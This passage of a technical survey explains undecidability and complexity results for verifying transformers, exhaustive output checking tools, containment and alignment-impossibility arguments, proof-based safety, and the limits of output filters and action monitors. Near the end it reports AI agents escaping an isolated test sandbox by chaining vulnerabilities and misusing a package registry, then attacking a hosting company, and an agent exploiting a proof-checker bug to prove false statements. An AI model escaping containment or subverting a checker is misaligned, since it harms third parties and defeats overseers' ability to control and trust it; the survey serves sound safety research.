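2. In the third layer, separate attention heads find the previous tile, the next tile and the neighbour in the next row. A feed-forward network then checks the rules.
3. The fourth layer passes any violation on to the last position, where the encoder accepts or rejects the input.

The encoder accepts exactly the correct solutions, so it accepts some input only if the puzzle has a solution.

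The proof also works with log precision, because the numbers grow only polynomially with input length. A single pass is still in TC0, so checking any one input is easy. The problem is undecidable because the search has no limit on input length.

Limiting inputs to n tokens makes the problem decidable for any computable encoder. It is then NP-complete if n counts towards the size of the problem, but NEXPTIME-complete if only the number of digits in n counts. NEXPTIME is the version of NP that allows exponential time for checking a solution. The difference is large because a limit of one million has only seven digits but allows inputs of a million tokens. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

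The undecidability proof uses hard attention and detailed position encodings. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether softmax attention would give the same result.

### Undecidability from counting alone

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) later proved undecidability for encoders without hard attention or position encodings. Every position in these encoders attends to the whole text and nothing marks the order of the tokens, so the answer depends only on how often each token occurs, and is the same for aab and baa. Even with only two attention layers and softmax, it is undecidable whether such an encoder accepts at least one input.

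The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients and only whole-number solutions allowed. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Diophantine equation has a solution. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues turn an equation into an encoder that accepts a text if its token counts solve the equation.

Take x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's and y is the number of b's. Every text also has one end marker, which stands for the constant 1. The text aaabb has six tokens including the end marker, and the encoder tests it as follows:

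1. The first attention layer gives every token equal weight, so it computes the shares of a's, b's and end markers as 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.
2. A feed-forward network keeps the value 3/6 at positions that hold an a and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. It does the same for the b's and the end marker with their own shares.
3. The second attention layer averages these values. Three of the six positions hold 3/6, so the average for a is (3/6) · (3/6) = 9/36. The other two averages are 4/36 and 1/36.
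4. The encoder computes 9/36 − 2 · 4/36 − 1/36 = 0, which shows that x = 3 and y = 2 solve the equation.

The second step needs only one unit, which computes max(0, u − (1 − v)), where u is the share and v is 1 at the matching positions and 0 elsewhere. An encoder accepts when its final value is positive, so it needs a way to test for zero. A whole number p is zero exactly when p + 1 and 1 − p are both positive.

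Averaging lets the encoder multiply counts. Undecidability requires at least two layers, and two are enough because any polynomial equation can be broken down into quadratic ones with extra variables. Softmax works as well as hard attention because both give equal weights when all the scores are equal. Log precision is sufficient.

Small changes to an equation can make an accepted text much harder to find. With 61 in place of 2, the shortest accepted text that contains any b's has 1,766,319,049 a's and 226,153,980 b's. Mathematicians can solve equations of this form, but for Diophantine equations in general there is no computable limit on how far one has to search.

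Encoders can learn this kind of counting, at least approximately. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax encoders to decide whether the number of b's in a text is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was about 99 per cent on texts of up to 500 letters and at least 94 per cent on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. The undecidability proof needs an encoder that never makes a mistake, so these results don't show that the theorem applies to trained encoders.

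*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that it is undecidable whether a program in C-RASP, a simple programming language, accepts at least one text. C-RASP programs can be converted into softmax transformers. They compare sums of counts and can't multiply counts by averaging, but Diophantine equations can again be translated into them. Theorists developed C-RASP to describe tasks that transformers learn easily, so limiting transformers to such tasks wouldn't make verification decidable.

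### Fixed precision makes the problem decidable but hard

All these undecidability proofs need more precise numbers for longer inputs. In the counting example, adding or removing one *a* changes a share by about 1/n, and a fixed number of bits can't represent such a small difference when n is large.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that one can decide whether an encoder accepts any input if it uses fixed-width numbers, with either softmax or hard attention. If the position encodings repeat with a fixed period, any long enough accepted input contains a stretch that one can cut out without changing the result. The stretch's length must be a multiple of the period, so that the tokens after it keep the same encodings. Repeated cuts leave an accepted input whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, so an algorithm needs to search only up to that length, which puts the problem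 in NEXPTIME.

That search is still enormous. The encoder's size includes its vocabulary, so with 100,000 token types, even a limit of 2^size would allow inputs longer than 10^30,000 tokens. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that for arbitrary position encodings, the problem is decidable but at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that, for another type of transformer, deciding whether it accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete. This type has no position encodings, and each of its attention heads reads exactly one position. A head may be restricted to earlier or later positions, and it breaks ties in score by choosing either the leftmost or the rightmost position. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Its complete problems provably need that much memory in the worst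 case, and under standard assumptions they also take doubly exponential time.

The proof uses another tile puzzle, in which each row has 2^N tiles. Since the transformer has no position encodings, the input itself gives each tile a column number in binary. For N = 4, a row looks like this:

0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

The transformer checks that the column numbers increase by one and that neighbouring tiles in a row fit together. To compare a tile with the one in the same column of the previous row, an attention head finds the most recent earlier tile with the same column number. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction finds the latest symbol on a tape square in much the same way. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with N, but the rows grow exponentially, so they are long enough to describe a Turing machine with exponential memory.

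A small transformer may accept only extremely long inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size is polynomial in n and whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. The input has to record every step of a machine running a binary counter with 2^n digits. This lower bound is about 4 billion symbols for n = 5 and about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. Testing all inputs up to a practical length would suggest that such a transformer accepts nothing.

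The upper bound comes from translating the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events in a sequence. The formula can be exponentially longer than the transformer, but checking it takes only memory polynomial in the formula's length.

Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is also EXPSPACE-complete. This would matter for proving that a compressed model behaves exactly like the original.

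The hardness proof requires transformers that handle large counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't handle them, because these may be easier to verify. They say the evidence is mixed on whether training produces such compact transformers, and they leave open whether fixed-precision softmax transformers can be equally compact.

### Checking short outputs exhaustively

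Some recent tools check many possible continuations of a single prompt. Under random sampling, these continuations form a tree that branches at every token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that builds part of this tree. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a limit, and it treats all other tokens as a single dead end. Storm, a program for analysing random processes, then calculates how likely the remaining tree is to produce a text with a certain property.

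The largest tree covered five-token continuations of "The player won because" by Mistral-7B. With a threshold of 80 per cent and a limit of 15 tokens per step, it had 260,351 states. Building the tree took about six hours, and the final analysis took another seven. A complete five-token tree for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have more than 10²² branches.

Much of the probability can lie outside the partial tree. If each step keeps just 80 per cent, five steps keep

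0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent,

and the limit of 15 tokens can reduce this further. Gross and colleagues found a 3.65 per cent chance that the text would lean towards male terms, but this counts only the texts in the partial tree. A result of zero would therefore not prove that the model never generates such a text. They also checked ten-token continuations, but with a threshold of 60 per cent and at most three tokens per step. This may cover as little as 0.6 per cent of the total probability.

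*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by tracking the unexplored probability. It always extends the most probable unfinished text, and a fixed program checks whether each finished text is acceptable. As in the approximation method for random sampling, the total probability of the texts that passed is a lower bound on the probability of an acceptable answer, and adding all the probability still unresolved gives an upper bound. Both bounds are valid whenever the search stops.

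They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, with answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as safe if an acceptable answer was at least 90 per cent likely, and as risky if it was less likely than that. The table shows the results for three of the models, where "open" means that the limits didn't settle the question:

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
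|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved 281 prompts risky, while a method based on random samples could prove only 52. But a "safe" prompt can still lead to an unacceptable answer up to 10 per cent of the time. The results also depend on the checking program, which for insecure code matches known patterns, because no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure.

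The method quickly becomes impractical for longer answers. In the tests on code and toxic text, the search aimed to resolve every text with a probability above 0.1 per cent. If each token has a probability of 90 per cent, a text falls below this level after 66 tokens, and a 1,000-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the search would stop long before reaching it.

For models with a chain of thought, Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the chains and applied the exhaustive search only to the short answers that followed. In the code task, they looked at chains in which the model had drafted code that passed the check. For 22 per cent of these chains in one model and 49 per cent in another, the final answer was still provably risky.

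Sampling also extended the results from single prompts to a large set of prompts. In the privacy task, the prompts combined requests for email addresses with instructions designed to make the model reveal them. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of these combinations were risky for each model. This estimate applies only to that set, not to all the prompts a user could write.

Runs of unlimited length can also be checked if the model keeps no record of earlier steps. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool for models that choose each action from a description of the current situation alone. The tool constructs only the situations the model can reach and passes them to the model checker Storm. If there are finitely many, Storm computes an exact probability even for runs with no time limit, because the model always responds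 to the same situation in the same way.

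## What undecidability does and does not show about proving a particular model safe

A developer who wants to deploy one model only needs a safety proof for that model, and undecidability doesn't rule that out. Several authors have used undecidability to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI, but their theorems rule out only a method that gives the right verdict on every possible system.

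### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known argument. It describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world. Containing the machine means stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires an algorithm Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm humans.

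The proof that no such algorithm exists is a standard reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine T and input I, one can write a program that first runs T on I, which has no effect on the outside world, and then does something explicitly harmful. This program harms people if and only if T halts on I.

This theorem is about all programs and all inputs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D can contain any input for such a machine, and that R's programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

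The assumptions don't quite support this conclusion, because a machine can run every program without its harmful actions depending on the results. Suppose a machine runs any program it receives but can only print the result, and printing harms no one. This machine is universal, yet it is harmless on every input. Now suppose that any program in the input can trigger a harmful operation. No algorithm can then decide which inputs lead to harm, just as no algorithm can decide which prompts make a universal transformer stop. But this machine is easy to prove unsafe, since some input makes it do harm at once.

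The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is much broader than the text, which says that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. Co-author Iyad Rahwan says in the release that a containment algorithm would be unusable because no one could tell whether it was still analysing a threat or had already stopped the harmful AI. A time limit solves this problem. A check that blocks every program it hasn't cleared within an hour always gives an answer, although it also blocks some harmless programs.

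Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that we may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) develops a formal theory of traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. It finds that Rice's theorem can't settle in general whether such traits are decidable. Rice's theorem is also a poor fit for harm, because it doesn't cover what a program does before it returns a result. The direct reduction from halting avoids this problem.

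### Aligning an arbitrary model

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that there is a judge, a program that reads a model's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every model, whether the judge would accept the model's outputs on all inputs.

The formal proof uses Rice's theorem, but the paper also adapts the self-referential argument from the halting problem. If a perfect verifier existed, one could build a model that runs the verifier on itself and gives an unacceptable answer exactly when the verifier approves the model.

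Melo and colleagues stress that their undecidability result concerns arbitrary models, and they don't conclude that alignment is impossible. They propose building models from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, combined only through operations that provably preserve it. This produces infinitely many different systems, all of which have the property.

Halting is the main example of a property that can be preserved when components are combined. Each layer of a neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts. For other properties, the choice of operations matters more. If several components each output a number between 0 and 1, averaging the outputs keeps the result in that range, but adding them may not. Useful operations that preserve harmlessness are much harder to find. One component might write a harmless list of ingredients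 and another a harmless list of steps, but the two lists together could explain how to make a weapon.

A language model with a token limit always finishes its answer, but an agent that calls it in a loop may run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that this makes it decidable whether the system is aligned but doesn't guarantee that it is, and that checking every input of L bits would take 2^L runs. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), makes the same argument under a more optimistic title.

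Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this helps only with a fixed system, whereas an advanced AI might rewrite its own code. The paper treats self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can verify a fixed system at a given moment, but concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

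Undecidability does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe, even one that keeps modifying itself. For example, a program that replaces itself every day with one that prints a larger even number never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that it will always print an even number. An AI system could similarly accept only modifications that come with a checked proof of safety, including a proof that the new version will apply the same rule. It would stay safe through any number of changes, but would have to reject safe modifications for which nobody had found a proof.

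### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal considers procedures that certify AI systems as aligned, and defines three requirements for them:

1. Soundness: the procedure never certifies a misaligned system.
2. Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all inputs.
3. Tractability: its running time is polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal argues that a procedure can meet any two of these requirements but not all three. The argument rests partly on the undecidability and NP-completeness results described earlier, and partly on the claim that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, which is never enough to tell all aligned systems from all misaligned ones.

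The paper illustrates this with a classifier that has a single parameter θ. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If none of the tests falls in that range, a sound procedure has to reject both classifiers, even though one is aligned. Agarwal shows that for any n tests, there is a boundary between aligned and misaligned at which the procedure wrongly rejects a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

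But this proof assumes that the procedure can get information about the system only by testing it. Agarwal's own definition gives the procedure the system itself as input, and anyone who can read θ can get the answer by comparing it with 0.05. The argument therefore limits outside testing, not proofs based on the weights. Verifying a large network is still far from easy even with access to its weights, but that is because of the complexity results rather than the finite number of tests.

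Completeness also matters less when someone has only one model to verify. If a sound check passes that model, it makes no difference how many other safe models the check would reject. Agarwal mentions existing tools that are sound and fast but incomplete. They calculate bounds on a network's outputs for a limited region of inputs.

### One program instead of all programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives the general reply to such arguments. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, even though no algorithm can predict every program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

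Alfonseca and colleagues make the same distinction when they define the halting problem, but they don't think it helps with superintelligence, because they expect such a machine to run arbitrary programs. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that doesn't, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing particular ones. CSER claims only that computability theory doesn't make prediction impossible, not that AI systems will be predictable in practice.

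The busy beaver problem shows that much can be proved about individual cases of an undecidable problem. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers believed that about 40 five-state machines would never halt but couldn't prove it. The proof of the fifth busy beaver value has since settled all of them, even though no algorithm can decide whether machines of every size halt.

Alfonseca and colleagues also say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. But Kang and Kim point to the seL4 operating-system kernel and a verified compiler, both from 2009. seL4 is written mainly in C, a general-purpose language, and its proof covers every sequence of requests that other programs can make. However, its programmers had to write it with verification in mind. It is also only several thousand lines long, and unlike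 the weights of a trained model, each line has a purpose that its programmers can explain.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs by using an invariant, which Kang and Kim describe as a property that holds at the start, is preserved by every step of the program, and rules out a violation. For example, a loop that adds 2 to a number x while x is even will never end if x starts out even, because adding 2 keeps it even. Such a proof doesn't have to go through all of the computer's states. Melo and colleagues suggest that verifying a computer requires a much larger computer, which in turn needs an even larger one to verify it, but that may be true only when verification goes through every state.

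Some programming languages apply this idea to every program. A reply in the forum discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source* points out that the type systems of Coq (now called Rocq) and Idris guarantee that accepted programs halt. Idris does this only if the programmer turns on a check for it. These languages typically require each recursive call to work on a smaller piece of the input, such as the rest of a list, which must eventually run out. They would reject a direct version of the procedure from the Collatz conjecture because it sometimes makes its number larger, even though it may well halt on every input.

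### A proof that a token never appears

A similar proof is possible for a transformer. Suppose that a model's last layer produces a vector h, and that each token's score is the dot product of h and the token's output weights, plus the token's bias. For tokens X and Y, write u for the weights and b for the biases:

score(Y) − score(X) = (u_Y − u_X) · h + (b_Y − b_X).

Suppose we know three things about the model:

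1. The length (norm) of h is never more than 10.
2. The difference between the two weight vectors, u_Y − u_X, has length 0.5.
3. Y's bias is 6 higher than X's.

A dot product can't be lower than minus the product of the two lengths, so the first term is at least −0.5 · 10 = −5. Therefore

score(Y) − score(X) ≥ −5 + 6 = 1.

Y always scores at least 1 point higher than X, so greedy decoding never selects X. This holds for every prompt and every output length, because the proof doesn't depend on the text or on what the earlier layers do. The 1-point lead also leaves some room for rounding errors.

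The limit on h can come from layer normalisation. If the last step rescales a vector with 100 entries so that their squares average 1, its length is 10. With 4,096 entries, the length is 64, and the proof no longer works for the same weights and biases because 0.5 · 64 = 32 is more than 6. Many models also multiply each entry by a learned factor after normalising, and the limit has to take this into account.

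Many current models have no output biases, but other proofs may still work. For example, if token X's weight vector is the average of those of tokens Y and Z, X's score is always the average of theirs, so it can't be higher than both.

This doesn't contradict the undecidability results. In the transformer that records a Turing machine's run, X gets the highest score after any token that records a halt. Some prompts contain such a token, so no valid proof could show that X never scores highest. The undecidable question is whether the model generates such a token from a given prompt, and the bias proof can't settle that.

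The proof also gives a much weaker guarantee for random sampling. A lead of 1 point guarantees only that X's probability is at most 1/(1 + e), or about 27 per cent, at each step. If Y's bias were 19 points higher instead of 6, its lead would be at least 14 points and X's probability would be below one in a million.

### Properties that depend on meaning

A proof that a model never generates the token "poison" doesn't show that it never writes the word, because it may still generate "poi" followed by "son". A program can look for every sequence of tokens that spells a word, but no fixed list of words defines "never explains how to make a poison". An explanation could be in another language, in code, or spread over several answers that look harmless. The same sentences might be acceptable in a toxicology textbook.

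A proof that a model is safe needs a precise definition of safety, and the arguments from undecidability assume that one exists. Alfonseca and colleagues assume an explicit operation that harms humans, Melo and colleagues assume a judge, and Agarwal assumes a mathematically defined alignment score. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. A trained classifier could provide a precise definition, but a proof would then show only that the classifier accepts every output, and the classifier may be wrong.

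Even with a good definition of a dangerous explanation, proving that a model never writes one would be much harder than the bias proof. The bias proof works because a single inequality about the last layer covers every step. Whether an explanation is dangerous depends on many tokens together, so a proof would need an invariant that describes how the model uses the text it has already written. Programmers can often state the invariants of their own code because they designed the code around them, but training produces weights without any such description.

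### How well incomplete methods do

Software verification shows how far incomplete methods can get with an undecidable problem. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could decide if a program terminates on all inputs. The test used 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. About two thirds of the programs do terminate on all inputs.

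The scoring heavily penalises mistakes. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, and a correct "doesn't terminate" earns 1 point, but only if it comes with a valid proof. "Unknown" earns nothing. An incorrect "doesn't terminate" loses 16 points, and an incorrect "terminates" loses 32.

Each model answered every question 20 times. Sultan and colleagues calculated one score from single answers and another from groups of ten, where any disagreement counted as "unknown". The last column gives the share of correct "doesn't terminate" answers that came with a valid proof.

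| System | Score, groups of ten | Score, single answers | Valid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON (verification tool) | – | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3,211 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 2,737 | 40.7% |
| UAutomizer (verification tool) | – | 3,334 | – |
| CWM | 3,129 | 1,491 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 225 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | −5,145 | 27.3% |

The best tool scored about 90 per cent of the maximum of 4,079, and GPT-5 scored about 86 per cent. Answering "unknown" when a model's answers to the same question disagreed helped the weaker models most. The comparison is inexact because the tools ran under fixed time and memory limits, while the models used different hardware and gave many answers to each question.

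To prove that a program doesn't terminate, a model had to describe an endless path through it as a graph, which UAutomizer checked. GPT-5 was nearly always right about which programs terminate, but almost 60 per cent of its correct "doesn't terminate" answers lacked a valid proof. Most of the rejected graphs had the right format but described a path UAutomizer couldn't confirm. The official competition accepts a proof if any of several checkers confirms it, so the models might have done somewhat better there.

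Part of the difficulty was the graph format. On 40 short programs, Sultan and colleagues also asked for the exact condition under which each program runs forever, such as "x is even" for the loop above. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct condition 87 per cent of the time and a valid graph 80 per cent of the time. On 40 programs whose conditions involved squares or products, it gave a correct condition only 77 per cent of the time.

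The models didn't have to prove termination, even though that claim covers all inputs. Even PROTON relies partly on checks that are only highly likely to be right when it reports termination. The scores therefore show that good guesses are possible for most of these programs, but they don't show that proofs are possible. The programs also weren't designed to be as hard as possible. GPT-5 did worse on longer programs and made many of its mistakes on programs that run several threads at once. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

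### When a search for violations finds nothing

A better model can also search for inputs that make a system violate a safety requirement. Suppose a model proposes inputs, a checker runs the system on each for a limited number of steps, and the search stops after a certain number of attempts. If the checker finds a violation, the system is unsafe. But Kang and Kim's result about token limits also applies to this search, so it will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, whatever computable method proposes the inputs and decides when to stop.

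The result applies whenever it is undecidable which programs are unsafe. Kang and Kim show that this holds if at least one program violates the requirement, and if running a harmless calculation before that program neither causes a violation nor prevents the later one. However good the model's proposals are, a series of failed attempts to find a violation looks the same whether none exists or the search hasn't reached one yet.

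The theorem shows that the search is wrong about infinitely many programs, but it doesn't establish that these are most programs, or how often the search is wrong about programs people actually use. Kang and Kim also leave out statistical evidence. They treat assurance as all or nothing, so in their account a system that has passed a million tests is no more assured than one that has passed ten. A million tests can show that failures are rare on inputs like those tested, but they provide little evidence about unusual inputs that an attacker might look for.

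Kang and Kim give the example of OpenAI's agents, which escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Searching for a proof is different, because one valid proof is enough. A language model can propose invariants, and a checker can reject the wrong ones. As long as the checker works, an unreliable model wastes time but doesn't lead to false conclusions. The search may still fail, since some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given theory.

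### Where risk remains after a proof

Kang and Kim identify four things that can still go wrong after a checker has accepted a proof of safety. One is a bug in the checker. Lean, a widely used proof checker, had several in 2026. Version 4.32.1 fixed a bug found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, and an OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of them to prove a false statement. Checking the proof with a second, independent checker reduces this risk.

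The axioms may also be inconsistent, but a proof that a violation never happens is wrong only if they are. If a violation did happen, some finite run would contain it, and the axioms could prove that too, so they would prove both the claim and its opposite. By Gödel's theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, but every proof from them relies on the assumption that they are consistent, which mathematicians have studied for a long time.

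The formal definition of safety may not match what people mean by safety. No checker can detect this mismatch, so people have to read the definition and judge whether it is right. The mismatch is probably the largest risk for properties that depend on meaning.

Finally, the deployed system may differ from the one in the proof. In the July incident, the sandbox contained a package registry, a server from which the agents could download software. The tests were based on the assumption that the agents could use it only to fetch packages, but they could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim say that a safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

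## Output filters and action monitors

A developer who can't prove anything useful about a model can still check its output. An output filter is a program that reads each finished text and passes or blocks it. An action monitor watches what an agent does, such as opening files or contacting other computers, and can stop the agent before its next action. Neither has to analyse the model, but both have to decide whether a text or action is forbidden, and that question can be undecidable too.

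### When a perfect filter exists

Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts, with all other texts permitted. Their filter can be any program that reads a prompt and the model's output and always halts with a verdict. A filter is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, so one that blocks everything is sound but useless. A sound filter is exact if it also passes every permitted output.

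By the main theorem, if the model can produce every finite text given the right prompt and random choices, then an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If an algorithm decides the policy, that algorithm is already an exact filter. For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact filter F. They can then find out whether any given text w is forbidden:

1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it produces w. This search always ends, because the model can produce every text.
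2. Give F the text w together with the prompt that led to it.
3. If F blocks w, it is forbidden. If F passes w, it is permitted.

The first step is necessary because F may depend on the prompt and only has to be correct for outputs that the model can produce from that prompt.

If the policy is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. Otherwise a finite list of corrections would make the filter exact. A sound filter never passes a forbidden text, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones.

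Under these assumptions, whether an exact filter exists depends only on the policy. Using a language model as the filter doesn't change this, even if it contains a full copy of the weights of the model it checks. Random choices don't help either. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, any randomised filter that always finishes is wrong with a probability of at least 1/2 on some output. If it were right more than half the time on every output, taking the majority verdict over all its possible coin tosses would give an exact filter.

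It can also be hard to tell whether a filter is sound. For any Turing machine M, one can write a filter that passes a text of n characters exactly when M halts within n steps. If M never halts, the filter blocks everything and is sound. If M halts after 1,000 steps, the filter passes every text of 1,000 characters or more. A policy that forbids infinitely many texts forbids some of these, so the filter is unsound. An algorithm that recognised the sound filters for such a policy would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. As with models, a proof about a particular filter may still be easy.

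The November 2026 technical report with these theorems is marked version 0.1. Amer and colleagues say several of the results are close to known ones. The proofs are short and use only standard facts about computability, so the draft status matters less than it would for an experiment.

### Phrases, arithmetic and programs

Checking a text for banned phrases is decidable. A finite automaton can do it in one pass, taking one step per character. It can also enforce rules that depend on some context, such as banning a word unless a certain other word immediately follows it. A rule that requires correctly nested brackets is too complex for a finite automaton, but it is still decidable.

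No filter can exactly enforce a policy that forbids every false statement about whole numbers and no true one, if the statements can use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". A filter can easily check a single calculation, such as 17 × 23 = 391. The difficulty comes from statements about all numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can list exactly the true statements in this language. No algorithm can list exactly the false ones either, because a statement is true exactly when its negation is false, so that list would also give the true ones. This makes the policy harder than the halting problem, for which an algorithm can at least confirm every "yes".

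Without multiplication, the policy becomes decidable. An algorithm can check any statement that uses only addition, such as "every number is either x + x or x + x + 1 for some x".

Training a model to generate only true statements would not avoid the problem. If such a model could generate every true statement of arithmetic, running it on all prompts and random choices would list them all, which no algorithm can do. Amer and colleagues prove that a model that never generates a false statement must miss infinitely many true ones.

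Under the third policy, a coding assistant might have to block every program that would ever delete a file and pass all others. The trace version of Rice's theorem implies that whether a program would ever delete a file is undecidable.

Changing the policy or restricting the programs can make it decidable whether a program obeys the policy. "Deletes a file within its first million steps" is decidable because the filter can run the program for that long. If the filter accepts only programs for which it can compute a limit on running time from the text, it can run each one to the end. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) discusses a third option, in which every program must come with a proof that it obeys the policy, so the filter only has to check the proof.

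Amer and colleagues also consider policies about what a text makes its recipient do. If the recipient runs any program it receives, exactly and with unlimited time and memory, no algorithm can decide which texts lead it to a harmful action. A programming-language interpreter comes close to meeting this condition, but people do not. Amer and colleagues stress that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

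### An earlier argument about censorship

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already applied Rice's theorem to output filters in *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (2024; first version 2023). They distinguish syntactic rules, such as a ban on certain words, from semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for harmful activities. Language models can write programs, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permissible. They conclude that it is undecidable whether a text should be censored for its meaning.

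The proof supports this only for texts that describe programs. It doesn't cover questions such as "does this text explain how to make a poison?", which have no formal definition. Rice's theorem doesn't cover what a program does before it returns a result, but the trace version does. Amer and colleagues add the converse, that a decidable policy always has an exact filter.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory, inputs and outputs. But they cite virus detection as evidence that judging programs is still difficult in practice. In their separate argument for outputs of limited length, whether a text is forbidden depends on what its reader knows. The policy is then not a fixed set of texts, so the theorem about exact filters doesn't apply. Where guarantees matter, they suggest using syntactic rules, which a program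 can check quickly.

### How much this limits real filters

The theorem assumes that the model can produce every text. A model that can only answer "yes" or "no" has an exact filter for any policy, since there are only two outputs to classify. For the policy on programs, however, it is enough that the model can write "run M, then delete a file" for every Turing machine M. Plain softmax sampling can produce every finite text if length is unlimited. Under greedy decoding or top-k sampling, one would have to show that the necessary texts are possible outputs, and Amer and colleagues note that unlimited memory alone doesn't guarantee this.

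Any limit on output length makes an exact filter possible in principle, because there are only finitely many texts within the limit and a table can hold the right verdict for each. But for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit n and produce the exact filter for that limit. Such an algorithm would make the policy decidable, since we could check any text w by producing the filter for w's length and running it on w.

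Even a modest length limit can include very hard cases. A program that simulates the 215-state machine from the discussion of ZF set theory, and deletes a file if the machine halts, should fit in a few thousand tokens. If ZF is consistent, the program is harmless, and an exact filter for texts of up to 10,000 tokens has to pass it. Such a filter exists, but ZF can't prove that it is exact, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. A sound filter could block the program, which would affect few users.

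Making infinitely many mistakes also doesn't determine how often a filter is wrong in use. A filter that judged every text of up to a million tokens correctly and blocked everything longer would block infinitely many permitted texts, but users might never notice. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy, any probability distribution over outputs and any error rate above zero, some sound filter blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. The filter passes the permitted texts on a finite list that covers nearly all the probability, and blocks everything else.

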